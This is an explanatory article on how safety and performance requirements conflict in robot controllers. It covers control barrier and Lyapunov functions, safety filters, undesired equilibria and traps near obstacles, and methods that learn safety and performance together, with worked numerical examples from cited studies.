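# Conflicts between safety and performance requirements in robot control, and learning the two together

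## What do safety and performance requirements ask of a robot controller?

A robot controller is the rule, nearly always a piece of software, that turns a robot's measurements of itself and its surroundings into commands for its motors. It usually has to meet two requirements. The performance requirement is that the robot get a job done, preferably fast and without wasting energy. The safety requirement is that it never enter certain situations along the way, such as touching a person or driving off a ledge.

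A safety or performance requirement can be easy to meet alone. A robot can avoid hitting walls by standing still, or take the shortest route by ignoring them. But combining two reasonable requirements can leave the robot stopped short of its goal, oscillating, or with no permissible command.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. Safety means that bad things do not happen, and its counterpart, liveness, means that good things eventually do. Control theory came to treat safety as staying inside a set of states and liveness as reaching a target state.

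### One robot and one pillar

A small robot on a flat floor has to travel from (0, 0) to (3, 5), with distances in metres, while staying at least 0.5 m from the centre of a round pillar at (1, 2). The straight line from start to goal passes about 17 cm from the pillar's centre, so the robot can't follow it without violating the safety requirement. *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields* (Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2020) uses these numbers, plus a second obstacle, to compare methods of collision avoidance.

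The state, written x, is the list of numbers needed to predict what the robot will do next under a given command. For the simplest robot it is just the position. For a two-wheeled robot, *Sampling-based Motion Planning via Control Barrier Functions* (2019) adds the heading. The action, u, is whatever the controller sets: a velocity in the simple case, forward speed and turning rate for the two-wheeled machine. The dynamics connect the two:

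x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x′ is the rate at which the state changes. The term f(x) describes how the state changes without any command (a drone falls, a trolley keeps rolling), and g(x) converts the command u into motion. The simplest robot has f = 0 and moves at exactly the commanded velocity, so x′ = u.

A feedback controller is a function k that repeatedly picks the action from the current state, u = k(x), so that it can correct for whatever has happened since the last command. One task controller for this robot is u = −(x − x_goal), which drives the robot straight toward the goal, regardless of the pillar, at a speed in metres per second equal to the remaining distance in metres.

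### Safety is a condition on every moment

A computer can check the requirement "keep clear of the pillar" if we write it as h(x) ≥ 0, where h(x) is the robot's distance from the pillar's centre minus 0.5. The states x that satisfy this inequality form the safe set. The set is invariant under a controller if a robot that starts inside it never leaves, and Ames and colleagues define a system as safe if its safe set is invariant.

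A run is either safe or unsafe in this sense, and a single violation makes it unsafe. For example, a ten-minute run fails if it spends a tenth of a second at h = −0.01, however well the robot drives the rest of the time.

A controller must check more than whether h is positive now, because an action that appears to break no constraint can still bring the system to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Suppose the controller sets the robot's acceleration instead of its velocity, so that speed becomes part of the state. If the robot can brake at no more than 1 m/s², it needs v²/(2a) = 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. If it is moving at that speed straight towards the forbidden zone and is 1 m away, it has not yet broken a constraint, but it can no longer stop before entering the zone.

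One remedy is to subtract the braking distance from the clearance and use the result as h. The new safe set is smaller, and a robot that can brake can stay in it. But it excludes some states from which the robot could have swerved to avoid a collision. Dokania and Nakka (2026), in *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC*, distinguish three sets: the states that count as collisions, the states that a known function certifies as safe, and the largest set from which some sequence of actions avoids collision forever. Computing the largest set exactly is generally intractable, so designers use a smaller one. This reduces performance because the robot has to avoid some states from which it could have stayed safe.

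Even with a good h, a controller needs a test that it can apply at each instant. A theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s gives one for the edge of the set: the robot stays inside exactly when h′, the rate of change of h, is at least zero wherever h = 0. Demanding h′ ≥ 0 everywhere would be far too strict, since the robot could then never move closer to the pillar, not even from across the room. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a looser condition that applies throughout the set:

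h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The function α is strictly increasing and α(0) = 0, so the robot may use up its safety margin, but more and more slowly as the margin shrinks. With α(h) = h, a robot with 3 m to spare may close in at up to 3 m/s, a robot with 10 cm to spare at up to 10 cm/s, and a robot at the edge may not close in at all. A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, in every state, at least one available action satisfies the inequality. A controller keeps the safe set invariant if it always picks such an action, its commands vary smoothly enough with the state, and the slope of h does not vanish at the edge.

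If a gust or a modelling error pushes the robot outside the safe set, h becomes negative and the right-hand side becomes positive, so the same inequality forces the robot back. The proof still applies only to the model. Dokania and Nakka, for instance, assume for their guarantee that the dynamics are perfectly known, that there are no disturbances, and that the full state is available to the controller.

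### Performance is a total over the run

For reaching a goal, the standard tool is a control Lyapunov function (CLF), a function V that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and that some action can always make decrease. The condition resembles the one for safety with the inequality turned round:

V′(x, u) ≤ −γ(V(x))

As before, γ is strictly increasing and zero at zero, so V has to fall faster the larger it is. If V is half the squared distance to the goal, the simple task controller gives V′ = −2V. Without the pillar, the robot would go from 5.8 m away from the goal to about 0.3 m away in three seconds.

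Using a single Lyapunov function both to reach the goal and to stay safe is needlessly restrictive, as Ames and colleagues explain in their 2019 overview. A Lyapunov function also confines the robot to each smaller level set it enters, so the robot may never back away from the goal by that measure, even where backing away is harmless. A barrier function only keeps the robot inside the safe set, where h can go up or down.

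Performance involves more than arriving. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) expresses the task as a cost, which adds up a term for each time step, based on the state and action, and a final term for where the robot ends up. For the robot and the pillar, the cost could be one point per step before arrival, plus a little for energy. A run with a total of 90 is somewhat worse than a run with a total of 80, but neither has failed. A single step can't be judged by itself, since a detour that adds to the cost now may lower the total later. Safety constraints, in their strictest form, must instead hold at each individual step.

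Reinforcement learning finds a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The robot tries actions, often in simulation, and receives a number called the reward after each one. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. Reward is cost with the sign reversed. Many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the future reward a policy will collect from a given state.

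The line between safety and performance requirements can blur. Brunke and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which always hold, from constraints that hold with a set probability and soft constraints, which the controller only has an incentive to respect. They class methods that cap the expected total of violations over a run as soft. Under such a cap, safety is measured as a total, just as performance is, so a policy can offset violations at one point with good behaviour elsewhere. "Safe" learning may therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

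### Correcting a proposed action

Suppose someone has already built the task controller and it ignores the pillar. A safety filter sits between that controller and the motors. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes it as a supervisory scheme that monitors the system continuously and adjusts its planned actions when they could lead to a catastrophic failure. In the CBF version, the filter solves a small problem at every instant:

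minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Among the actions that meet the barrier condition, the motors receive the one closest to what the task controller proposed. If the proposed action already meets the condition, they receive it unchanged.

At the start of the example, the robot is at (0, 0) with 1.74 m of margin. The task controller proposes a velocity of (3, 5), which would reduce that margin at 5.8 m/s. With α(h) = h, the margin can shrink at no more than 1.74 m/s, so the filter reduces the velocity toward the pillar to that limit and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. The resulting velocity is roughly (1.18, 1.35): the robot slows from 5.8 to 1.8 m/s and turns about ten degrees to the right, away from the pillar. With α(h) = 5h, the first command would have passed unchanged, and the filter would have intervened later, closer to the pillar. Even the choice of α is therefore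 partly a decision about performance. In the two-obstacle simulation by Singletary and colleagues, for every α they tried, the filtered robot reached its goal without oscillating.

The correction slows progress at that first instant, when V falls at a rate of about 10 instead of the 34 it would have had without the filter. To keep the original rate and also satisfy the barrier condition, the robot would have had to move sideways at more than 50 m/s, which no ordinary floor robot can do. In the 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues put both inequalities into one optimisation and allowed the progress condition to be relaxed.

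Filters of this general kind have been tested outside simulation. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) fitted one to a modified F-16 fighter jet, with a human pilot in the role of the task controller. They flew fourteen test scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-forces, altitude and permitted airspace. Their filter blends the pilot's command with a ready-made backup manoeuvre rather than solving the minimisation above. The backup's share grows as the aircraft nears the edge of the region from which that manoeuvre still works. They report that the filter kept the aircraft within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break one. This is encouraging, although the report comes from the people who built the system.

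### Writing requirements down

A specification is a requirement in a form that a machine can check or optimise. The function h, a cost and a reward are all specifications. So is a formula in temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually". In temporal logic, the example is written as "always h(x) ≥ 0, and eventually within 10 cm of the goal".

Small differences in the wording of a safety rule can change what a machine may do. El Mabsout (2022), *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, gives two versions of a rule for an oven. The first requires the temperature to stay below 400 °F at all times. The second, written in temporal logic, requires that whenever the temperature exceeds 400 °F, it drops below that mark within a second and stays there for at least ten. An oven that briefly reaches 410 °F breaks the first rule but can satisfy the second. El Mabsout also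 describes an extension of temporal logic that scores how far a system is from violating a formula. An optimiser can use this score to search for a controller that satisfies the formula by a wide margin rather than barely.

### What a robot can learn, and what "co-learning" means

An engineer could work out everything described so far by hand. Brunke and colleagues point out that the dynamics, the cost function and the constraints may each be partly or wholly unknown at the start, and that data can then improve either the policy or the safety filter.

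In the pillar example, the robot might learn the controller that steers it toward the goal, or the filter, including how early to step in. It might learn h or V, which are certificates, functions whose properties prove something about the controlled robot. Finding a valid certificate by hand is often the hardest part of the job. The robot might also learn value functions, either for future reward or for the smallest safety margin it would reach from each state under the best available control. Or it might learn the requirements, for instance by inferring from people's driving how much room to leave around a pillar.

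Engineers often take these tasks one at a time: train the policy first, then look for a proof that it is safe. Wang (2022), in *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, observes that this order often fails to produce any certificate, even after many rounds of retraining and checking, and proposes to carry out learning and verification jointly. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) updates the policy and the parameters of its certificate in a single procedure, with neither fixed beforehand. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, survey a whole family of methods that search for a policy and its proof together, so that the safety requirement already influences training. (They write the safe set as h ≤ 0, the reverse of the convention above.)

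The field has no settled name for learning safety and performance together. "Co-learning" is a working term for any method that adjusts the safety and performance parts of a controller in one learning process, so that each affects the other. It includes work that researchers publish as joint synthesis, concurrent learning or co-optimisation. Training a policy to drive well under a fixed half-metre rule and filter is not co-learning, because the policy adapts to the filter but the filter never changes. It becomes co-learning if the same training process also adjusts the filter, for example by changing α where the robot keeps getting held up, while still requiring h to stay non-negative.

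## How do the two requirements come into conflict?

Safety and performance requirements can conflict in three ways. At some moment, there may be no action that satisfies both. The robot may have a safe action at every moment but still stop before reaching its goal. Or it may keep moving without reaching the goal, either circling or drifting away. The first two are closely related because the usual remedy for the first is to relax the performance requirement, and a robot that keeps relaxing it can end up standing still.

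### No action satisfies both conditions

Adaptive cruise control is a standard example, and Ames and colleagues built much of their 2016 paper around it. The driver sets a speed, and the car should reach it while keeping a safe distance from the car in front. If the car in front is driving slower than the set speed, the car behind can't do both.

In an illustrative example, one car follows another that drives at a steady 20 m/s, but the driver of the car behind has set a speed of 30 m/s. The controller chooses the following car's acceleration u. The safety rule is to stay at least two seconds behind, so h = D − 2v, where D is the gap and v is the following car's speed. For the task, V = ½(v − 30)² must fall at a rate of at least 0.2V.

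Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s as well. V is then 50, and the progress condition becomes u ≥ 1, so the car has to accelerate at 1 m/s² or more. With a gap of 50 m, the barrier condition (with α(h) = h) allows any acceleration up to 5 m/s², so anything from 1 to 5 m/s² satisfies both conditions. The upper limit falls to 1 m/s² at a gap of 42 m and to zero at 40 m, where h = 0. Below 42 m, no acceleration satisfies both conditions. With a gentler progress condition, the conflict starts at a smaller gap, but it still occurs, because any such condition requires some acceleration and at 40 m the barrier condition allows none.

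The conflict is worse when the safety condition requires more braking than the car can produce. Suppose the car approaches at 30 m/s and the gap is 60 m, so that h is again zero. The barrier condition now requires braking at 5 m/s² or harder. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the controller has no permitted action, even if it ignores the set speed. The car would break the two-second rule but not hit anything, since it closes only 12.5 m of the gap while losing the extra 10 m/s. This h is therefore not a valid CBF for this car on this road, and the designer has to choose another that takes the braking limit into account.

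### Letting the task give way

Earlier methods put the conditions for safety and for reaching the goal into a single control law. As Ames and colleagues point out, such a method offers no control law when the two conflict. Their alternative is to rank them. The controller solves a small optimisation at every instant:

minimise ‖u‖² + p·w² over u and w

subject to V′(x, u) ≤ −γ(V(x)) + w

and h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

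This is a quadratic program, meaning that the quantity to minimise contains squares and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Computers solve small quadratic programs very quickly. The new unknown w is a slack variable that measures how far the robot falls short of the required progress, and the positive weight p sets how heavily that shortfall counts. The barrier condition has no slack variable, so safety is a hard constraint and progress is a soft one.

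Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) explain in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* that the program always has a solution if h is a valid CBF and the motors have no limits. Some action satisfies the barrier condition, and a large enough w makes the progress condition true whatever that action does to V. But V may then stop falling, or even rise, so the program doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. Tan and Dimarogonas give the example of a docking spacecraft, which stays safe by avoiding a collision but fails its mission if it doesn't reach precisely the right orientation.

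In the cruise-control example at 40 m, the program returns u = 0 and w = 10. The car settles behind the lead car at 20 m/s. This is what a passenger would want, since the car cannot safely drive at 30 m/s at that moment.

The slack can also reduce performance where there is nothing to avoid. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, worked out the states in which a robot under this program can come to rest. Some are in open space, where the robot's natural drift exactly balances a push towards the goal that is proportional to p. For example, suppose a wind carries a robot along a straight track at 0.5 m/s, V is half the squared distance to the goal, and γ(V) = V. The robot comes to rest 1 m downwind of the goal with p = 1, and still 10 cm downwind with p = 1000. Tan and Dimarogonas removed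 these open-space rest points by starting from a controller that already makes V fall everywhere and using the program only to correct it. Their modification also removes one type of rest point on the edge of the safe set, but others remain there.

### A trap behind a round obstacle

An undesired equilibrium is a state other than the goal at which the controlled robot comes to rest. Reis and colleagues showed that one can appear even in a very simple setting, with a robot that moves at exactly the commanded velocity (x′ = u) and a single round obstacle on an otherwise open floor.

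The goal is at (0, 0). The obstacle has its centre at (0, 3) and a radius of 1.5, so it sits directly above the goal. The task function is

V = ½(λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂²), with λ₁ = 6 and λ₂ = 1

A sideways error therefore counts six times as much as a vertical error of the same size. A robot that follows the slope of V first corrects its sideways position, then moves down the vertical axis until it reaches the top of the obstacle at (0, 4.5), where it stops. In the simulation by Reis and colleagues, even a robot that starts at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, fails to reach the goal.

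The paper plots this trap, and a short calculation that isn't in the paper shows why it exists. Once the robot is on the obstacle's edge, the barrier condition prevents it from moving inwards, and the task can only pull it along the edge, in whichever direction reduces V. The robot's motion therefore depends on how V changes along the edge. The table gives V at various angles from the top of the obstacle, for λ₁ = 6 and for a rounder task function with λ₁ = 2.

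| Angle from the top | V with λ₁ = 6 | V with λ₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 30° | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| 60° | 12.1 | 8.7 |
| 90° | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| 120° | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| 180° | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With λ₁ = 6, V has a dip along the obstacle's edge, with its lowest point at the top. To get round the obstacle from there, the robot would have to move 66° along the edge while V rose from 10.1 to a peak of about 12.2. A robot that touches the edge within 66° of the top slides back up to the top and stays there. With λ₁ = 2 there is no dip, and the robot slides off to one side and reaches the goal.

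The dividing line between these two cases follows from a small step s along the edge, away from the top. The step moves the robot sideways by about s, which raises V by ½λ₁s². The edge also curves downwards, so the robot drops by about s²/3. At a height of 4.5 this lowers V by 1.5λ₂s². Together:

V ≈ 10.125λ₂ + ½(λ₁ − 3λ₂)s²

For the values in the paper, λ₁ − 3λ₂ = 3, which is positive, so V rises in both directions from the top and the top is a trap. With λ₂ = 1, the trap disappears when λ₁ drops below 3. The robot still stops if it lands exactly on the top, but the slightest push sends it round.

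This result differs slightly from the theorem in the paper. At a rest point on the edge, the slopes of V and h point the same way, so ∇V = c∇h for some number c. According to the theorem, the point attracts nearby robots if the matrix H_V − cH_h is positive definite, where H_V and H_h contain the second derivatives of V and h, which describe their curvature. At (0, 4.5), c is 3 and the matrix has 3 and −2 on its diagonal. A positive definite matrix can't have a negative diagonal entry, so the paper's own example doesn't meet the stated condition. This doesn't make the theorem false, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof only requires the matrix to be positive in directions along the edge, where its value is 3, in agreement with the calculation above. Curvature at right angles to the edge doesn't matter because the barrier condition alone determines the motion in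 that direction. Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, state the test in this form, for a much wider class of robots and for several obstacles.

This example shows a different conflict from the one on the motorway. At (0, 4.5), with γ(V) = V, the progress condition requires the robot to move down at 2.25 m/s or more, and the barrier condition forbids it to move down at all. If both were hard constraints, no action would satisfy them. With slack, the robot stands still, much like the car stuck behind the slower car. But the car had no way to reach its set speed, whereas the robot has a safe route to the goal on either side. The safety rule is sound, and only the shape of V keeps the robot from reaching the goal.

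Whether the robot gets stuck also depends on the obstacle's size. If the radius were 0.5 m with the same centre, the edge would curve away faster, the critical value of λ₁ would rise from 3 to 7, and the robot with λ₁ = 6 would get past. The same task function can therefore work among thin posts and fail at a large column. A designer may have chosen λ₁ = 6 for good reasons, such as bringing the robot quickly to the middle of a corridor, and making V rounder would lose some of that benefit.

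Reis and Aguiar call a task function V compatible with a barrier h if the goal is the only stable rest point that the two produce together. In the example, V is compatible when λ₁ is below 3. For quadratic V and h and two classes of robot, they show how to turn an incompatible V into a compatible one. Other methods remove traps by optimising the task controller and the safety filter together.

They also argue that a trap can make the robot unsafe as well as delay it. The robot rests on the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, and may stay there indefinitely, so a small disturbance or modelling error can push it out of the set. Designers who expect this have to add generous safety margins, which reduce performance further.

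### Why retuning the filter doesn't help

A safety filter behind an existing task controller can produce the same traps as the quadratic program with slack in the example. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, studied such filters on a robot whose task controller alone reaches the goal from everywhere, and found an exact condition for the undesired equilibria. With the standard filter, a robot with x′ = u comes to rest at a point on the obstacle's edge if the task controller would drive it into the obstacle there at right angles to the edge. Unlike the program with slack, the filter creates no rest points in open space.

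The function α doesn't appear in this condition, and changing it doesn't move the undesired equilibria or stop them from attracting nearby robots. Describing the same safe set with a different h doesn't help either, at least within a broad class of such functions. If a robot gets stuck against an obstacle, an engineer has to change the task controller, the shape of the safe set, or the way the filter measures the size of a correction.

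Changing the task controller doesn't always remove the traps. For a simple linear system in the plane with a nonconvex obstacle (one with a dent or hollow), Mestres and colleagues report traps that persist for every stabilising task controller of the type they consider. In another of their examples, the rest points fill a one-unit length of the safe set's edge, whichever stabilising linear controller the designer picks. However, if the system has two state variables but only one input, and the obstacle is an ellipse, there is exactly one undesired equilibrium and it is unstable, so it isn't a trap. With two inputs, there can be more undesired equilibria and some can be traps, so a robot that can move freely in every direction is not necessarily easier to keep from getting stuck.

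### Circling and drifting away

A filtered robot that fails to reach its goal can circle forever instead of stopping. Mestres and colleagues constructed a three-dimensional example in which the goal is at the origin and a ball of radius 1 has its centre at (2, 0, 0). Without the filter, the robot spirals in to the goal. Its distance from the first axis shrinks six times as fast as its position along that axis, while it turns about the axis at one radian per second. The filter cancels the motion into the ball, and on one ring on the ball's surface, only the turning is left. A robot on this ring goes round it every 6.3 seconds and gets no closer to the goal. The ring exists for every choice of α and every h that describes the same ball.

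The example proves that a filter can create an endless cycle, but it doesn't show that robots would fall into one. Its numbers match those of the round obstacle above, at two-thirds of the size and with a third dimension added. The ring lies at 66° from the point of the ball farthest from the goal, the same angle at which V peaked along the obstacle's edge. The turning doesn't affect the slope, so the earlier calculation still applies, and it shows that the ring repels. A robot slightly to one side of the ring slides into a trap at (3, 0, 0), and a robot slightly to the other side slides round the ball and reaches the goal.

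For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues show that cycles can't occur if α(h) = ah with a large enough a. Every robot whose path stays within some bounded region then settles at a rest point, either the goal or an undesired equilibrium. So the choice of α can prevent cycles, although it can't remove a trap. The result assumes a filter that acts continuously. Ames and colleagues warn of another source of oscillation in older methods that impose a condition only at the edge of the safe set. The commands from these methods jump when the robot reaches the edge, so the controller may switch rapidly back and forth, which is called chattering. The looser barrier condition, which acts before the robot reaches the edge, is meant partly to avoid this.

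A robot can also move further and further from its goal while respecting the safety rule at every moment. A small example, built from a general result by Mestres and colleagues, is a cart on a track. The controller sets the cart's acceleration, and the goal is to stand still at position 0. The safety rule is that the velocity must be at least the position minus 1. At the goal, the cart satisfies this rule by a margin of 1 m/s. But at position 2, it has to move away from the goal at 1 m/s or more, and the required speed increases as it gets further away. Three seconds later, it is more than 20 m from the goal.

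No controller can bring this cart back without breaking the rule, so the problem doesn't come from the filter or the task controller. The two requirements can't both be met from any starting position beyond 1 m, even though a permitted action always exists if the motor is strong enough. Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some safe set that causes this conflict. The rule for the cart is contrived, and the proof doesn't show that such rules are common in practice. Mestres and colleagues also show that, for ordinary obstacles of limited size and any bounded set of starting points chosen in advance, a linear α with a steep enough slope keeps the filtered robot within a bounded region.

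### What no continuous controller can avoid

Making V rounder turned the trap behind the obstacle into an unstable rest point, but no choice of V would have removed the rest point. This problem affects every controller of the form u = k(x) whose commands vary smoothly enough with the state, whether or not it uses barrier functions.

A rubber band lying on the floor around a pillar shows why. Suppose each point of the band is a possible starting position and moves as the robot would from there. Since the controller's commands don't jump, neighbouring points stay close together, so the band may stretch and bend but never tears. If the robot reached the goal from every starting position, the whole band would eventually gather in a small patch around the goal, with the pillar outside it. But a band that lies flat on the floor can't get off a pillar without tearing, which would require the commands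 to jump, or passing through it, which would mean a collision. So from at least one starting position, the robot never reaches the goal.

In the plane, with a bounded obstacle and a steep enough α, Mestres and colleagues have ruled out both cycles and drifting away. A robot that starts there must therefore come to rest somewhere, so there is at least one undesired equilibrium. In three dimensions, the argument using a balloon around a ball-shaped obstacle also shows that some start fails, but it doesn't show that the robot stops, because the robot might circle instead.

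They also show that a single bounded obstacle in the plane always produces one more saddle than traps, and so an odd number of undesired equilibria, as long as each equilibrium is one or the other. A saddle is a rest point that robots approach along one line and leave in all other directions. For example, the round obstacle with λ₁ = 6 has a trap at the top and two saddles at the peaks of V, 66° to either side. As λ₁ decreases, the saddles move towards the top, and at λ₁ = 3 they merge with the trap and leave a single saddle.

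One saddle and no traps is therefore the best possible outcome. The robot then fails only from starting positions on a single curve, which has no area, so a start chosen at random almost certainly succeeds. The curve has to exist because robots that start on opposite sides of it pass the obstacle on opposite sides, and a continuous controller has to switch somewhere in between. The pillar in the first example also has such a curve. The filtered robot passes the pillar from (0, 0), but from (0, 0.5), where the line to the goal runs through the pillar's centre, it would slow down and stop at about (0.72, 1.58).

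Walls around the robot are easier to deal with than an obstacle in its way. If the safe set is a bounded region in one piece without holes, such as an empty room, the undesired equilibria in the plane include as many traps as saddles, and there may be none at all. There are none if the walls follow a level curve of a Lyapunov function for the task controller, because the robot then never moves towards a wall in a way that would make the filter act. However, Mestres and colleagues also give an example of a trap in a convex safe set.

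The rubber-band argument applies only to continuous controllers that react solely to the robot's current state, so it doesn't cover a controller that decides to pass on the left and remembers its decision. Reis and colleagues proposed a controller in between, which rotates V about the goal whenever the robot is near the obstacle and the direction the task drives it is close to lining up with the direction into the obstacle. The current angle of rotation acts as a kind of memory. In their simulations, this freed every robot that the original program had trapped, and they claim a proof that no rest point remains on the edge. But Tan and Dimarogonas object that the proof assumes the enlarged program always has a solution. The simulations can't settle whether it does, because they covered only a handful of starting points.

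An unstable rest point can still delay a robot. Suppose the robot in the round obstacle example has a task controller that moves it down the slope of V, followed by a safety filter. Near the top, a small sideways offset grows at a rate of 3 − λ₁ per second. With λ₁ = 1, a robot that arrives 1 mm off centre is 10 cm off centre after about 2.3 seconds. With λ₁ = 2.9, the rest point is still unstable, but the same robot needs about 46 seconds, long enough that an observer would probably think it was stuck.

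## Can safety be added after the task controller is built?

A safety filter added to a finished task controller can trap a robot beside an obstacle, as in the round-obstacle example. Engineers still often build robots this way because it saves a lot of work. The loss in performance depends largely on whether the task controller was trained with the filter in place.

### One filter for many tasks

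A warehouse robot's task may change from fetching boxes to counting stock, but the rule against hitting people stays the same. If a separate filter enforces that rule, engineers can check the filter once and then change the task controller as often as they like. Without the filter, they would have to check that every new version of the controller is safe. A filter also works when nobody can retrain the task controller, such as when a person steers the robot with a joystick.

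In *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested one safety filter on three tasks, using a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart had to stay within 0.5 units of the centre during each task: balancing the pole, holding the cart at 0.4 units, and moving as fast as possible. For each state, the filter learns a linear inequality that separates permitted actions from forbidden ones. The barrier condition is a special case of this inequality.

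One version of the filter learned from a safe set that the researchers designed by hand, and the cart never broke the rule. Another version learned by trial and error and allowed a few violations. With either version, the policies did about as well at their tasks as unfiltered ones. For comparison, Lavanakul and colleagues trained policies for safety and performance together, using a penalty for violations whose weight changes during training. These policies learned more slowly and broke the rule more often. The researchers attribute this mainly to learning safety and performance at the same time, which they associate with unstable changes in the weight. But they tried only one joint method, so the result is weak evidence about joint learning in general.

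Some safety rules are hard to write as a function of distances and speeds. To write "don't spill the sweets" this way, an engineer would need to know where every sweet is and how the bag deforms. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built filters that learn such rules from camera images. They call these latent safety filters, after the latent state, a compressed description of what the cameras show.

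The filter uses a learned world model to predict how the latent state will change after an action, and a classifier, trained on images labelled as safe or failed, to recognise failures. A safety value function and a fallback policy are then trained using the world model's predictions instead of the real robot, with the policy trained only to avoid failure. When the robot runs, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and allows the action if the predicted state has a safety value above a threshold. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

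Nakamura and colleagues tried the design on three tasks:

- A simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. From 250 starting states where an exact controller could stay safe, the image-based fallback policy succeeded in 240. A version with access to the true state succeeded in 246.
- A simulated arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The task policy alone toppled a block in 36% of 50 runs, although its training had included a penalty for this. With the filter the figure was 20%, and the arm completed the task in all the other runs. A rival filter based on estimated risk had to choose between 28% failures with 4% of runs unfinished, and 22% failures with 70% unfinished.
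- A real robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any.

For the third task, the researchers deliberately trained a poor policy by imitation. A person demonstrated lifting the bag from its closed end while the opening was sealed, so the demonstrations included no spills. In 15 runs without the filter, the policy spilled sweets 11 times. With the filter, it spilled them 4 times, and three of those spills were of a single sweet. The filter hardly affected a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet with or without it. It also stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upwards, but let the operator lift it by the open end.

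With 15 runs in each group, the true reduction could be well above or below 63.6%. For the poor policy, the researchers counted spills, so it is unclear how often the filtered arm still lifted the bag. The filter worked on Skittles bags in new colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, probably because stiffer bags move differently. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong. The argument that engineers need to check a filter only once is therefore much weaker for this kind of filter than for one with a proof.

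### Pushing against the filter

A task controller designed without the filter will keep proposing actions that the filter forbids. Suppose a warehouse robot moves one square per step and receives a one-point penalty for each step, with each penalty weighted 0.9 times as much as the one before. The packing station is three steps away through an aisle, or five steps away by a longer route. The total discounted penalty is 2.7 through the aisle and 4.1 by the longer route, so a controller trained without safety rules takes the aisle.

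Now people start working on the second square of the aisle, and an engineer adds a filter that keeps the robot off that square. The robot enters the aisle, and when its controller tries to move onto the square, the filter sends the robot back to the junction. There the controller chooses the aisle again, so the robot goes back and forth forever, at a total cost of 10, although a safe route costs 4.1. If the filter made the robot wait in the aisle instead, the robot would wait forever, at the same cost.

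*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier reports of such oscillation. Some researchers conclude that the task controller must take the filter into account. The warehouse robot would indeed learn to take the longer route if it trained with the filter switched on, because entering the aisle would bring no benefit.

### A filter that didn't help drones

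The robot in the aisle stays safe and only loses time, but an override can also interfere with safe behaviour that a policy has already learned. Zongo and Wei (2026) studied this in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, using simulated traffic of about 65 small delivery drones on crossing and merging routes. Each drone follows its route and can only hold its speed, or speed up or slow down by about 2.6 m/s each second. A near-collision means two drones come within 100 m of each other.

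A policy trained on accurate positions produced 0.02 near-collisions per run. Zongo and Wei then falsified the satellite positions by up to 60 m and the speeds by up to 2 m/s, always in the way that best hid the danger. With the largest falsifications, near-collisions rose to 0.67 per run.

One study compared two ways to make a trained policy safer without changing it. Both first work out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions. An action filter then checks the policy's chosen action against a barrier condition for that situation and, if the action fails, replaces it with the nearest one that passes. An observation filter instead gives the policy that situation as if it were the true one and leaves the policy's action unchanged.

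Zongo and Wei ran each setting 100 times. The action filter made no measurable difference to safety, even in its most cautious setting, which overrode nearly every decision when the positions were almost accurate. The observation filter, in its best setting, cut near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, averaged over the levels of falsification. But when the positions were accurate, it raised the rate from 0.02 to 0.08, because the policy was reacting to dangers that weren't there.

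The action filter's results also depended on how early it reacted to approaching traffic. For a drone directly behind another, d metres away and closing at c metres per second, the barrier function is

h = d² − 100² − τdc

where τ is a weight in seconds. The filter allows h to shrink by at most 20% per second. Take two drones 300 m apart, closing at 20 m/s, with accurate positions. For τ = 1 s, the rear drone may choose any of its three actions. For τ = 5 s, it may no longer speed up. For τ = 20 s, h is already negative and the drone has to slow down at once, although it could hold its speed for another six seconds and still brake in time.

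Zongo and Wei report that safety got worse as τ increased, and that at τ = 20 s the filtered drones did worse than unfiltered ones. However, the caption of the corresponding plot describes the filtered drones only as approaching the unfiltered level, so it is less certain that the filter did harm than that it failed to help. They attribute the result to a mismatch between the policy, which had learned to resolve encounters over many steps, and the filter, which looks one second ahead and interrupts those manoeuvres. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the filter's other weaknesses, such as having only three coarse actions to choose from.

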